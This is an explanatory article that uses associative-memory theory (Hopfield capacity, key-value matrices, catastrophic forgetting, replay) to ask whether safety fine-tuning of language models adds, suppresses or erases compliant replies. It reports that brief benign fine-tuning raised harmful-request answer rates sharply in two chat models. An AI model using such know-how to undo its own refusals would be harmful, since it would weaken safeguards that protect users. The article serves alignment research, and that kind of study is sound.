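# Associative memory and the fragility of safety fine-tuning: does safety training add, suppress or erase?

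## What is an associative memory, and why compare safety training to one?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train the network first on a huge body of text and then on examples of good behaviour. Part of this later training, called safety fine-tuning, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. An associative memory is a much simpler system, which researchers have built since the 1950s. It stores pairs in shared weights and returns the second member of a pair when it receives the first as a cue. Because every pair is stored in the same weights, each new pair can disturb the old ones, which makes associative memory a tempting model for the fragility of safety fine-tuning.

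Oddly, a model can lose most of its refusals after brief training on harmless data and still keep most of its knowledge, though some models keep less than others. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two freely downloadable chat models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Training on ordinary data like this, with no harmful content, is usually called benign fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B went from answering 7.3% of a set of harmful test requests to answering 63.6%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. Llama-3.1-8B went from answering 6.2% of the harmful requests to answering 75.4%, but its MMLU score fell further, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing earns about 25% on MMLU, so Qwen lost roughly a tenth of its score above chance and Llama nearly a third.

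How much fine-tuning weakens refusals also depends on the model and the dataset. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), a smaller Llama model still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after training on school mathematics problems, but 49.6% after training on Alpaca with the same recipe.

Still, the gap between refusals and knowledge needs explaining. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as a kind of forgetting, in which new training shifts weights that the safe behaviour depends on. That leaves open what the model forgets. If it now answers a request it used to refuse, either it could answer all along or 100 harmless examples restored the ability, and the second is hard to believe. An associative memory is about the simplest system in which we can write down what happens to an old response when the system learns a new one.

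### Two pairs in one matrix

*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces associative memory with the example of a traveller who has seen the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Later, hearing Paris mentioned reminds the traveller of the tower. Paris is the key, or cue, and the tower is the value, the answer stored for it. Suppose the traveller has also seen the Colosseum in Rome, and one small memory has to hold both pairs.

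Keys and values are vectors, that is, lists of numbers. Let the key for Paris be k₁ = (1, 0) and the key for Rome k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Let the value for the Eiffel Tower be v₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and the value for the Colosseum v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). To store a pair, the memory forms the outer product vkᵀ, a grid that holds every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k. It then adds the grids together:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

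The resulting weight matrix W has rows (0.44, −0.48) and (1.08, 0.64). The top-left number, 0.44, is 0.8 from the Paris pair minus 0.36 from the Rome pair, but you can't recover that split from 0.44 alone. Both pairs share the weights in this sense. With more pairs, W is still the sum of all the outer products.

Retrieval takes two steps. Multiply W by the key, then compare the result with each candidate value by taking the inner product (multiply matching entries and add them up). The candidate with the highest score is the answer. For the key Paris the first step gives

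Wk₁ = v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁)

The first term is the value that the memory should return. The second is crosstalk, the unwanted contribution of the other pair, and its size depends on the overlap (inner product) of the two keys. Here the overlap is 0.6, so the Eiffel Tower scores 1 and the Colosseum 0.6. The memory returns the right answer with a margin of 0.4, where the margin is the score of the right answer minus that of its strongest competitor. The margin would be 1 if the keys were at right angles, because their overlap would be zero, and it would be 0 if the keys were identical. A vector space has a limited number of directions at right angles to one another, so crosstalk builds up as the memory stores more pairs, which limits its capacity.

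Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, use this construction to model how a language model might hold facts. The keys are vectors for input tokens, the candidates are vectors for the tokens that the model can output, and the memory returns the candidate with the highest score. They contrast it with the Hopfield network, the best-known associative memory, which has to reproduce a stored pattern exactly. Picking the best entry from a fixed list is easier and closer to what a language model does when it chooses its next token.

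### How a model comes to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The result is a base model with broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then continues with scraps of web text about federal funds and the Gregorian calendar.

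Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a chosen set of questions with good answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text is now always a well-behaved reply. For safety training, according to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), developers restrict the data to demonstrations of refusal and examples filtered by category of harm. A refusal is a reply that declines the request, often with a short apology. The aim is for the model to refuse harmful requests and still help with ordinary ones.

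In preference training, people or other models judge which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights directly on the pairs. Both methods give the model an example of what *not* to say, which supervised fine-tuning does not. Lambert notes that under DPO and similar methods the probabilities of both replies often fall, with the rejected one falling further. This bears on what safety training does to the old response, because a method that makes the unwanted reply less likely does more than supply a new one.

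All of these methods can change every weight in the model, as the training in the Guo experiment did. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an alternative that uses fewer computing resources. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the methods that leave the original weights unchanged and learn a small correction to go with them. The correction to a matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a correction of rank 32, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In the terms of the previous section, this correction is a sum of at most 32 outer products, so LoRA limits how many independent key–value pairs a round of training can write into each matrix.

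Unlearning has the opposite aim from most training. Jia and colleagues define it as removing all the information in one set of data while preserving performance on another, but their formula is weaker than this definition. It requires the model's outputs on the unwanted data to change greatly, but sets no condition on what remains in the weights.

The standard measure of refusals is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The percentages for Qwen and Llama above are attack success rates, and a second language model judged whether each reply was unsafe. The name is awkward when the only "attack" is 100 harmless examples. The rate also covers only the model, but a company that offers a chatbot may add filters that block harmful inputs or outputs.

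### Adding, suppressing, erasing

After pretraining, the weights hold a compliant reply a to a harmful request with key k, stored as the term akᵀ. Safety training then makes the model produce a refusal r instead. What happens to the old term akᵀ?

Safety training may only add a refusal alongside the old reply, leaving the old reply unchanged. Similarly, someone whose bank issues a new PIN learns the new number and can often still recite the old one. In the matrix, training adds the term 1.5rkᵀ to akᵀ. The refusal then scores 1.5 and the old reply still scores 1, so the memory returns the refusal.

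Suppressing means that the old reply stays in the weights but something keeps it from the output. For example, a phobia patient who learns to sit calmly near a spider in a clinic still has the fear, according to *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*; the treatment inhibits its expression, and the fear can return in a different setting. In a model, akᵀ would remain in W, but a later component would cut the old reply's score from 1 to, say, 0.2, so even a weak refusal would score higher.

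The remaining possibility is that training erases the old reply from the weights. Typing a friend's new phone number over the old one in a contact list erases the old number, and no cue will bring it back from that list. In the matrix, training subtracts akᵀ, so the old reply scores zero for that request.

Psychologists have had the same argument about animals. In a conditioning experiment, an animal learns that a tone predicts a shock, and the experimenter then plays the tone alone until the animal stops reacting. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classical theory of conditioning, treats the second phase as unlearning. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes that assumption as widely accepted to be wrong, because the reaction can return simply with time. One alternative is that the second phase adds a new memory, which competes with the old one for retrieval. The account of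 phobias combines adding with suppressing, because the cue gains a new meaning and the old response is inhibited.

Adding, suppressing and erasing can also happen together in a language model. A model has many layers, and training might add a refusal in one, suppress the old reply in another and partly erase a few associations in a third. Whether training erases the old item also depends on whether that item is the knowledge needed to answer a dangerous question or the habit of answering it. Training could erase much of the habit and leave the knowledge intact.

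The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, a well-known view from the paper *LIMA*, implies that erasing should be rare. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but he thinks the hypothesis draws the wrong lesson from this. He argues that developers now put far more computing power into the later stages, and that those stages change more than style. He expects light training only to draw out what the model already has, and the heaviest training to do more. If he is right, whether safety training adds, suppresses or erases may depend on how much of it there was.

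### What the comparison assumes

The comparison depends mainly on the assumptions that refusals are stored in the same weights as facts and that the same kind of update puts them there.

It is plausible but unproven that refusals and facts share the same weights. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, as a stack of associative memories whose keys overlap, so that recall mixes in values from other pairs. Guo and colleagues likewise assume that general knowledge and representations of harmful content share one parameter space. Where refusals are stored is still a research question, and *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) tries to find the weights that carry them. If they turned out to occupy weights that facts hardly use, there would be little crosstalk between the two, and the comparison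 would explain much less.

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) proves the second assumption for a simplified case, in which a single matrix between fixed input and output vectors is trained with the usual next-token objective. Each training step changes the matrix by a weighted sum of outer products, where the weight on each candidate output is its probability in the training data minus its probability under the model. Suppose that for some harmful request the model puts 90% on complying and 10% on refusing, and the training example is a refusal. The step adds 0.9rkᵀ and subtracts 0.9akᵀ, both multiplied by the step size. So one ordinary update on one refusal both strengthens the new pair and weakens the old one. The objective depends only on how far the refusal outscores its competitors, so a model can do very well on its safety training whether much or little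 of the old pair is left. Preference training uses the same form of update with different weights.

In a real model, all the layers change together, so the keys that reach a given matrix shift during training instead of staying fixed. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) also notes that the one-matrix setting isolates storage and retrieval from the rest of what a model does with a sequence of text.

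Refusals also differ from facts in how many keys share a value. Nichani and colleagues prove their main result about a single matrix for facts in which no two keys have the same answer, whereas thousands of different requests lead to much the same refusal. If r is the value for every one of those keys, the separate terms combine into one outer product, r(k₁ + k₂ + …)ᵀ, with a single summed key. Overlap between keys is then partly a help, because a harmful request that never appeared in training can still score highly for refusal if its key resembles the sum. A harmless request whose key resembles the sum will also get some of that score.

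## How many associations can a memory hold?

In the example of Paris and Rome, one extra pair cut the margin from 1 to 0.4. A memory with hundreds of pairs gets crosstalk from all of them at once, and with enough pairs it starts returning wrong answers. Researchers first worked out this limit for the Hopfield network. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) proposed the network as a model of how a large group of simple neurons could act as a memory.

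### The limit of the Hopfield network

The network has N neurons, and each is either on (+1) or off (−1). A pattern x is a list of N such values, like the pixels of a black-and-white picture. To store P patterns, the network adds up their outer products:

W = (x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + x_Px_Pᵀ)/N

This is the matrix memory of the previous section, except that each pattern serves as its own key and value. The rule for setting the weights is called Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, because it strengthens the connection between two neurons each time a pattern puts them in the same state. To retrieve a pattern, we start the network in a damaged copy of it. The neurons then update one at a time, each taking the sign of the sum of its weighted inputs, until none of them changes.

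For a pattern to count as stored, the network should at least stay there when it starts there. Starting at x₁, the inputs to the neurons are

Wx₁ = x₁(x₁·x₁)/N + x₂(x₂·x₁)/N + … + x_P(x_P·x₁)/N

Since x₁·x₁ = N, the first term is x₁. This is the signal, which pushes every neuron towards its correct state with strength 1. All the other terms are crosstalk. If the patterns are random, the crosstalk at one neuron is a sum of about P × N values, each equally likely to be +1/N or −1/N. Each value has variance 1/N², so the total has variance P/N. *Learning About Learning* (Caprioti, Haas and colleagues, 2026) goes through this derivation and then approximates the sum by a bell curve. A neuron flips to the wrong state if the crosstalk opposes the signal and is larger than 1.

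For a network of 1,000 neurons this gives:

| Patterns stored | Typical size of crosstalk | Chance that a neuron flips | Wrong neurons after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.08% | about 1 |
| 150 | 0.39 | 0.5% | about 5 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 1.3% | about 13 |

The 13 wrong neurons out of 1,000 are only the errors of the first step, and they can cause more. Each one sends the wrong input to all the others, which weakens the signal. The crosstalk also grows. A neuron flips in the direction the other patterns push it, so each flip moves the network a little closer to those patterns and strengthens their push on the remaining neurons. With few patterns, each round of flips causes fewer flips than the last until they stop, but with too many, the errors keep spreading and the network ends up far from the pattern where it started.

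Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15N patterns for a network of N neurons. In his simulations with 100 neurons, the network almost always recalled 5 stored patterns exactly. With 15 patterns, about half came back with fewer than 5 errors, and the rest changed into quite different patterns. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to calculate a limit of 0.138N for very large networks. Just below this limit, the network settles into a state with about 1.5% of its neurons wrong, about four times the error after the first update at that load. Above it, their equations have no solution in which the network stays near the stored pattern, so recall breaks down suddenly.

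The two numbers agree more closely than we should expect, given the differences in Hopfield's setup. His neurons took the values 0 and 1, and he noted that switching to ±1 doubles the storage at a given accuracy. His networks were also small, and his criterion was loose. The 0.138 figure has held up well, though. *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (Stojnic, 2026) lists later corrections that move it only to 0.1382. The physicists' method is not a rigorous proof, and the lower bound mathematicians have proved for the same kind of recall is 0.113.

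The limit depends on what we count as successful recall. If a given pattern must be recalled without error, the limit is about N/(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. If every stored pattern must be recalled without error, it falls to N/(4 ln N), according to the summary of classical results in *On a Model of Associative Memory with Huge Storage Capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017). A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore hold roughly 36 patterns if all of them must be perfect, 72 if a given one must be, and 138 if a small fraction of errors is allowed.

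Overloading a network doesn't remove its patterns. With 200 patterns in 1,000 neurons, W still contains the full outer product of every one. If we subtracted 100 of those products, the network could again recall the other 100 with about one wrong neuron each. Hopfield found a trace of the stored patterns in an experiment with 500 patterns in 100 neurons. None of them was stable, but he could usually tell a stored pattern from a new one because the neurons began to flip faster for new ones. Since a memory can fail to return an item that is still in its weights, a model's failure to give an old response after safety training is weak evidence that the training erased it.

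### False memories and similar patterns

The network can also settle into stable states that nobody stored, known as spurious states. The simplest is a stored pattern with every neuron reversed. It is stable because reversing all the neurons also reverses all their inputs.

Other spurious states are mixtures of stored patterns. In a mixture of three random patterns, each neuron takes the state that at least two of them share. The mixture agrees with each pattern on about 75% of the neurons, so its overlap with each, divided by N, is about 0.5. Ignoring crosstalk from any other patterns, the input to the neurons is then 0.5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), which has the same sign as the mixture at every neuron, so no neuron changes state. Amit and colleagues found that these three-way mixtures are stable only when fewer than about 0.03N patterns are stored. They also found a kind of spurious state that exists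 at every load and resembles no stored pattern in particular.

Hopfield stored 5 patterns in 30 neurons and started the network from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern, and 5% ended very near one. The other 10% ended in spurious states, which were stable but "of no obvious meaning".

Overload can also lead a model to learn what its training items have in common, rather than end in noise. In Pham (2026), *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, image generators trained on a small set of pictures reproduce those pictures. With more training pictures than the model can memorise, spurious images appear, and they are most frequent around the change from copying to generalising. With more pictures still, the model produces mostly new images.

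So far the patterns have been random, which keeps their overlaps small. Similar patterns interfere much more. Hopfield stored seven random patterns in a network of 100 neurons, plus an eighth made by changing some neurons of one of the seven. When the two similar patterns differed in 30 neurons, both were usually stable. When they differed in 20, they usually still had separate stable states, but those states had moved away from the stored patterns. When they differed in 10, the two often merged into one.

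The signal and the crosstalk explain why. Two patterns that differ in 10 of 100 neurons have an overlap of 80, or 0.8 after dividing by N. At those 10 neurons, the second pattern pushes with strength 0.8 against the first pattern's signal of 1, leaving a margin of 0.2. The other six patterns add random crosstalk of typical size 0.24, so for ±1 neurons about one in five of the differing neurons flips at the first step. Each flip makes the state more like the second pattern. With 30 differing neurons, the margin is 0.6 and fewer than one in a hundred flips.

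Similarity can also help when the aim is to recall what the patterns share. Stojnic studies a network that stores several noisy copies of each of many hidden patterns, but never the hidden patterns themselves. The network can still settle close to a hidden pattern, because its copies reinforce each other wherever noise hasn't changed them. The number of hidden patterns it can recover depends on how many copies of each it stores and how noisy they are. Safety training that pairs thousands of harmful requests with much the same refusal may be closer to this case than to storing unrelated facts.

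### What better weights can do

The limit of 0.138N patterns comes from the Hebbian rule. The rule adds each pattern to the weights regardless of whether the network can already recall it or whether adding it disrupts recall of another pattern. The same network can store more patterns with other weights.

In 1987 and 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated the maximum number of patterns a network could store under any learning rule. She worked out how many choices of weights would keep all the patterns stable, and how many patterns it takes before no such choice remains. For random patterns the limit is 2N, where N is the number of neurons, so a network of 1,000 neurons could hold 2,000 patterns instead of the 138 it can hold with the Hebbian rule.

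We can see where the 2 comes from by looking at a single neuron. It has about N incoming weights, and each pattern puts one condition on them, that the neuron's total input must have the right sign. With up to N patterns, we could usually choose weights that give the total input an exact value for every pattern. Getting only the sign right is easier, and N weights can satisfy about 2N random sign conditions.

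The margins shrink to zero as the number of patterns approaches 2N. Near that limit the patterns are still stable, but the network can hardly repair a damaged cue. Correlations between patterns lower the Hebbian rule's capacity, but for some kinds of correlation the best weights can store more than 2N patterns.

For language models, the limit for the best possible weights is probably a better guide than the Hebbian limit. Their training changes the weights in proportion to the remaining error, as in the update of 0.9rkᵀ − 0.9akᵀ in the previous section, so unlike the Hebbian rule, it can correct for crosstalk.

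### Key–value memories

The key–value matrix from the previous section is closer to a language model. It only has to give the right value the highest score. If W is a d × d matrix that stores n key–value pairs, the score of candidate value vⱼ for key kᵢ is vⱼᵀWkᵢ.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved how many pairs such a matrix can hold when the keys and values are random and every key has its own value. In the limit of large n and d, some matrix retrieves all n pairs if d² is above 2n ln n by any fixed percentage, and no matrix does if d² is below it by any fixed percentage.

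A rough calculation with the sum of outer products shows where the formula comes from:

1. The right value scores about 1.
2. Two random vectors of length about 1 in d dimensions have an overlap of about 1/√d. Each stored pair (k, v) adds (vⱼ·v)(k·kᵢ) to the score of a wrong candidate vⱼ. That is a product of two such overlaps, so its typical size is 1/d.
3. There are n of these contributions with random signs. They partly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of √n/d.
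4. The right value has to beat the luckiest of its n − 1 competitors. The largest of n random draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size.
5. The limit is where this strongest competitor also scores 1, so √n/d × √(2 ln n) = 1, or d² = 2n ln n.

The logarithm therefore comes from requiring the correct answer to outscore every wrong candidate. For d = 1,000, the formula gives about 46,500 pairs. A typical wrong candidate then scores only 0.22 in magnitude, but the highest-scoring of the 46,500 reaches about 4.6 times that.

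The sum of outer products can't quite reach the true limit by itself, because the score of the right value also varies from key to key. Among tens of thousands of keys, a few have both a low score for the right value and a high score for a wrong one. Barnfield and colleagues show that the plain sum retrieves every pair if d² is above 8n ln n, which allows about 13,200 pairs for d = 1,000. Nichani and colleagues had needed d² to grow like n(ln n)⁴. To reach the true limit, Barnfield and colleagues store all the pairs in most of the matrix and use a small separate block to correct the few keys that fail.

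They prove by contradiction that nothing can do better. For the right value vᵢ to beat a competitor vⱼ, the inner product of W with the matrix (vᵢ − vⱼ)kᵢᵀ must be positive. Below the threshold, they find positive multiples of these matrices that add up to zero. If W met every requirement, the same multiples of the inner products would add up to something positive, but their sum must be zero because the matrices add up to zero.

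The result holds for very large memories, but the limit seems to be somewhat higher at realistic sizes. Barnfield and colleagues trained matrices of seven different sizes and found that they stored more pairs before breaking down than 2n ln n predicts. They conjecture a correction that fits these results closely and raises the limit for d = 1,000 from 46,500 to about 67,000 pairs.

A million weights can hold 138 patterns in a Hopfield network but 46,500 pairs in a key–value memory, mostly because each pair requires storing less information. A Hopfield pattern specifies 1,000 neurons, which is 1,000 bits, while picking one value out of 46,500 takes only about 15.5 bits. In total, the Hopfield network stores 138,000 bits and the key–value memory about 720,000, roughly five times as much.

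Even past the limit, the right answer often ranks near the top. Suppose we store 100,000 pairs as a sum of outer products with d = 1,000, about twice the limit. A typical wrong candidate's score has a magnitude of 0.32, so for a typical key about 78 of the 100,000 candidates beat the right one. The memory gives a wrong answer, but the right answer still outranks more than 99.9% of the alternatives.

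A matrix can hold more associations if it is trained only to rank the right value among the top candidates, not first. Barnfield and colleagues train W so that the right value scores higher than the average of its strongest competitors, for example the top 1%, instead of the single strongest one. By their formula, a matrix with d = 1,000 could do this for nearly all of about 123,000 pairs. They point out that ranking among the top candidates may be enough inside a larger network, where later layers can narrow the choice.

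So when the old reply to a harmful request is no longer the top answer, it may have dropped to a random place in the ranking, or it may be just behind the refusal, where a small change in the weights could put it first again.

### Dense associative memory

Some associative memories hold far more than any of these. A Hopfield network's capacity is limited because every stored pattern pulls the neurons towards itself with a strength proportional to its overlap with the current state. With 100 neurons, the correct pattern has an overlap of 100 and a random pattern typically about 10, so the correct one pulls only ten times as hard. A few dozen random patterns can together outweigh it.

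In dense associative memories, which Krotov and Hopfield introduced in 2016, the pull grows faster than the overlap. If the pull grows as the cube of the overlap, the correct pattern pulls 1,000 times as hard as a typical random one, and the number of patterns the network can hold grows as N³ instead of N. If the pull grows exponentially, the correct pattern pulls e⁹⁰ (about 10³⁹) times as hard.

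Demircigil and colleagues proved that the exponential version can store nearly 2^(N/2) random patterns, which for 100 neurons is about 10¹⁵. One might expect such a crowded memory to be useless for repairing damaged cues, but it isn't. If we also want the network to correct 10 wrong neurons out of 100, their bound still allows about 100 million patterns. (The proof is for large N, so these figures only give the scale.)

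Most dense memories need new weights for every pattern they store, because they compare the current state with each pattern separately, as Hoover, Chau and colleagues explain in *Dense Associative Memory Through the Lens of Random Features* (2024). A Hopfield network can add up its outer products and then discard the patterns, because the same N² weights serve however many patterns it stores. According to *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025), a dense memory for K patterns in D dimensions takes on the order of D × K numbers. For 100 million patterns of 100 neurons, that is 10 billion numbers, against 10,000 weights in a Hopfield network of the same size. The dense memory's capacity is exponential in the number of neurons, but it is not unusually large relative to the number of parameters. The version with the cubic pull can use a fixed set of shared weights, but it needs about N⁴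 of them to hold on the order of N³ patterns of N bits each.

Separate storage also makes patterns easy to erase. If a pattern has its own row of weights, deleting that row removes it without affecting the others. In a shared matrix, removing a pattern without affecting the others requires knowing exactly what to subtract.

Hoover and colleagues put a dense memory back into a fixed set of shared weights by using random features to approximate the comparison between state and pattern. In one demonstration, they stored 20 small colour images in 200,000 numbers, about 20% fewer than the images themselves take up, and recovered them from copies with the bottom 40% covered. Compressing the memory further makes retrieval errors larger.

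## What does storing a new association do to the old ones?

A language model learns most of its facts first, its refusals later, and often something else after that. This order doesn't affect the capacity limits above, but it does affect what a trained network forgets. We can see why by working out what a single training step does to pairs the memory already holds.

### One training step

Take a matrix memory W in which value v has the score v·Wk for key k. To train it on key kⱼ and value vⱼ, we turn the scores for kⱼ into probabilities and change W so that vⱼ becomes more likely. (The probability of a value is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all values.) The standard loss is minus the logarithm of vⱼ's probability. Its slope with respect to the score of any value is that value's probability, minus 1 if the value is vⱼ. Each score depends on W through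 the outer product of its value and the key, so a step of size η down the slope changes the matrix by

ΔW = η(vⱼ − v̄)kⱼᵀ

Here v̄ is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. The update that added 0.9rkᵀ and subtracted 0.9akᵀ was an example of this formula.

To find the effect on another key kₕ, we multiply ΔW by kₕ and compare the result with each value. The score of value v at kₕ moves by

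η × v·(vⱼ − v̄) × (kⱼ·kₕ)

The last factor, the overlap of the two keys, determines how much of the change reaches kₕ. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why a language model that learns about invented places can start to give wrong answers about real places with similar names.

Suppose kⱼ is a harmful request and kₕ a harmless one that resembles it, with an overlap of 0.6. There are only two possible replies, complying and refusing, and at first the model complies with each request 90% of the time. To keep the sums short, let all the vectors have length 1, the two reply vectors be at right angles, and η be 1. One step of refusal training on the harmful request raises the score of refusing by 0.9 and lowers the score of complying by 0.9. The harmless request was not in the training data, but its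 scores move by 0.54 in the same directions. Repeating the step gives:

| Training steps on the harmful request | Harmful request refused | Harmless request refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 2 | 69% | 40% |
| 3 | 81% | 49% |
| 4 | 86% | 55% |

Each training step changes the scores less as refusing becomes more likely. Each score moves by 0.9 in the first step but only by 0.19 in the fourth, because by then the model usually refuses and v̄ is close to the refusal vector.

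With more than two possible replies (still at right angles), each step weakens each competing reply in proportion to its probability. If the model had one common way of complying and a hundred rare ones, the step would weaken the common one and leave the rare ones almost unchanged.

The effect on the old pair also depends on whether the refusal example has the same key. If it does, training on it partly erases the old pair. If the keys only overlap, the old pair's outer product stays in the sum, but the training step adds crosstalk to what the old key retrieves.

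An old answer is in danger of changing when the total crosstalk from new pairs becomes comparable to its margin. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that when many new pairs have unrelated values, their crosstalk partly cancels, so the total typically grows with the square root of the number of pairs. It also grows in direct proportion to the size of the overlaps, so storing a hundred times as many pairs does about as much damage as making the overlaps ten times larger.

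Refusals are a worse case because they all have roughly the same value. The changes they make to what a nearby key retrieves add up instead of cancelling, until the model is likely to refuse the training requests themselves.

### Collapse or gradual forgetting

A Hopfield network of N neurons can store about 0.138N patterns. Past that limit, it loses all of them at once, even the most recent. To prevent this, Parisi (1986), in *A memory which forgets*, proposed capping the strength of each weight. The network then forgets its oldest patterns and can go on learning new ones indefinitely.

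*Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network* (Lepre, 2026) works through Parisi's rule, in which each new pattern moves every weight up or down by 1/√N, or about 0.03 for 1,000 neurons. A weight that would pass the bound stops there. Only the size of the step relative to the bound matters, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't affect recall. With a bound of 0.35, a weight that starts at zero reaches the bound on the twelfth step in the same direction. If two weights with different histories then receive the same long run of upward steps, both end at the bound, and the information they held about earlier patterns is lost because their values no longer show that they ever differed.

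In Parisi's simulations, a network with a well-chosen bound could always recall the last 0.04N patterns, or 40 for 1,000 neurons. A low bound erases patterns quickly, while a high one lets more noise build up. Lepre calculates that the best bound is about 0.35, and that above 0.755 the network can't recall any pattern.

Lepre also finds that the noise is the same for patterns of every age, so an old pattern disappears because its own signal has faded. In the overfilled Hopfield network, every signal is still at full strength, but the noise overwhelms them all. Both networks settle somewhere else when we give them a stored pattern, even though the first has largely erased the pattern and the overfilled one still holds all of it.

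Gradual forgetting reduces capacity. Mézard, Nadal and Toulouse (1986), in *Solvable models of working memories*, studied a network that rescales all its weights after each new pattern, so that their overall size stays fixed and old patterns fade. In simulations, it could recall about the last 0.059N patterns, less than half the Hopfield limit. They also showed that, when recall has to be very accurate, no scheme that stores patterns at different strengths has a higher capacity than one that stores them all at the same strength.

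Such a network never forgets a pattern that keeps recurring among a stream of new ones, provided the gaps between its appearances are short enough. The gaps can be much longer than the time the network would remember a pattern presented only once, because each appearance adds to what is left of the earlier ones.

### Catastrophic interference

By the late 1980s, researchers were training layered networks with backpropagation, the method developers still use to train language models. Backpropagation uses a network's errors to work out how to change each weight. These networks could correct their errors on what they were currently learning, but they forgot earlier material very quickly.

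In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on 17 sums that involve the number one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it had learned them all, they trained it on the 17 corresponding sums with the number two and kept testing it on the old ones. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the share of old sums the network got right fell from 100% to 20% within the first five rounds of new training, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth.

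People forget more slowly than this. In a classic experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first adjectives only gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it again lost the old pairs abruptly. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting of well-learned items, and found that more learning could make the networks worse at telling studied items from new ones.

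French attributes catastrophic forgetting mostly to overlap between the patterns of activity inside the network. The sums 5 + 1 and 5 + 2 share most of their input but need different answers, so correcting the network's answer to one pushes its answer to the other in the wrong direction. He says forgetting is most likely when very similar inputs need quite different outputs. Safety training is an extreme case because it often teaches the model a new reply to a request it could already answer.

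Early researchers tried several ways to reduce the overlap between items, such as making only a few units active for each one. This reduced forgetting but made the networks worse at generalising to new examples and at telling items apart. A safety-trained model faces the same trade-off, because the overlap that helps it refuse unfamiliar harmful requests also makes its refusals vulnerable to later changes.

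A network that gives a wrong answer may still retain some of what it learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained networks on the old items and measured how long relearning took. Networks that seemed to have forgotten the items completely could often relearn them very quickly, which implies that much of the old learning had survived. Later work found that in some cases of catastrophic forgetting, little is left to speed up relearning.

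Pretraining can also protect a network. McRae and Hetherington found in 1993 that the problem disappeared in later learning if they first trained the network on random examples from a highly regular domain. New examples then resembled what the network had already learned and required only small changes. This might help explain why the chat models in the Guo experiment kept much of their knowledge after training on 100 harmless examples, but not why they lost most of their refusals. However, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to learn one thing after another.

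### Why replaying old items helps

The simplest remedy is to mix some old items in with the new ones, which researchers call rehearsal or replay. Every version in French's review reduced forgetting.

Replay works because, under the update formula, the size of each step depends on how likely the correct answer already is. If a step on a new item makes an old answer less likely, the next step on the old item is larger and pushes the answer back up. If the old answer is still very likely, the step is close to zero and hardly disturbs the new item. Suppose, in the example with the two requests, that we follow each refusal step on the harmful request with a step that trains the model to comply with the harmless one. After four rounds, the model refuses the harmful request 75% of the time and the harmless one 17% of the time, compared with 86% and 55% without replay. Replay slows the new learning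 a little, but further rounds improve both replies because the two keys differ enough for one matrix to give each request its own reply.

Replaying old items while training on new ones works only if some setting of the weights gives the right answer to both, because replay doesn't add capacity. It keeps training from moving towards settings that suit only the new items. Developers can mix safety examples into later training for the same reason.

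The old items may no longer be available for retraining. In 1995 Robins instead fed random inputs into the trained network and recorded its outputs. These input-output pairs roughly capture what the network has learned, and mixing them with the new items greatly reduced forgetting, though less than the original items would have.

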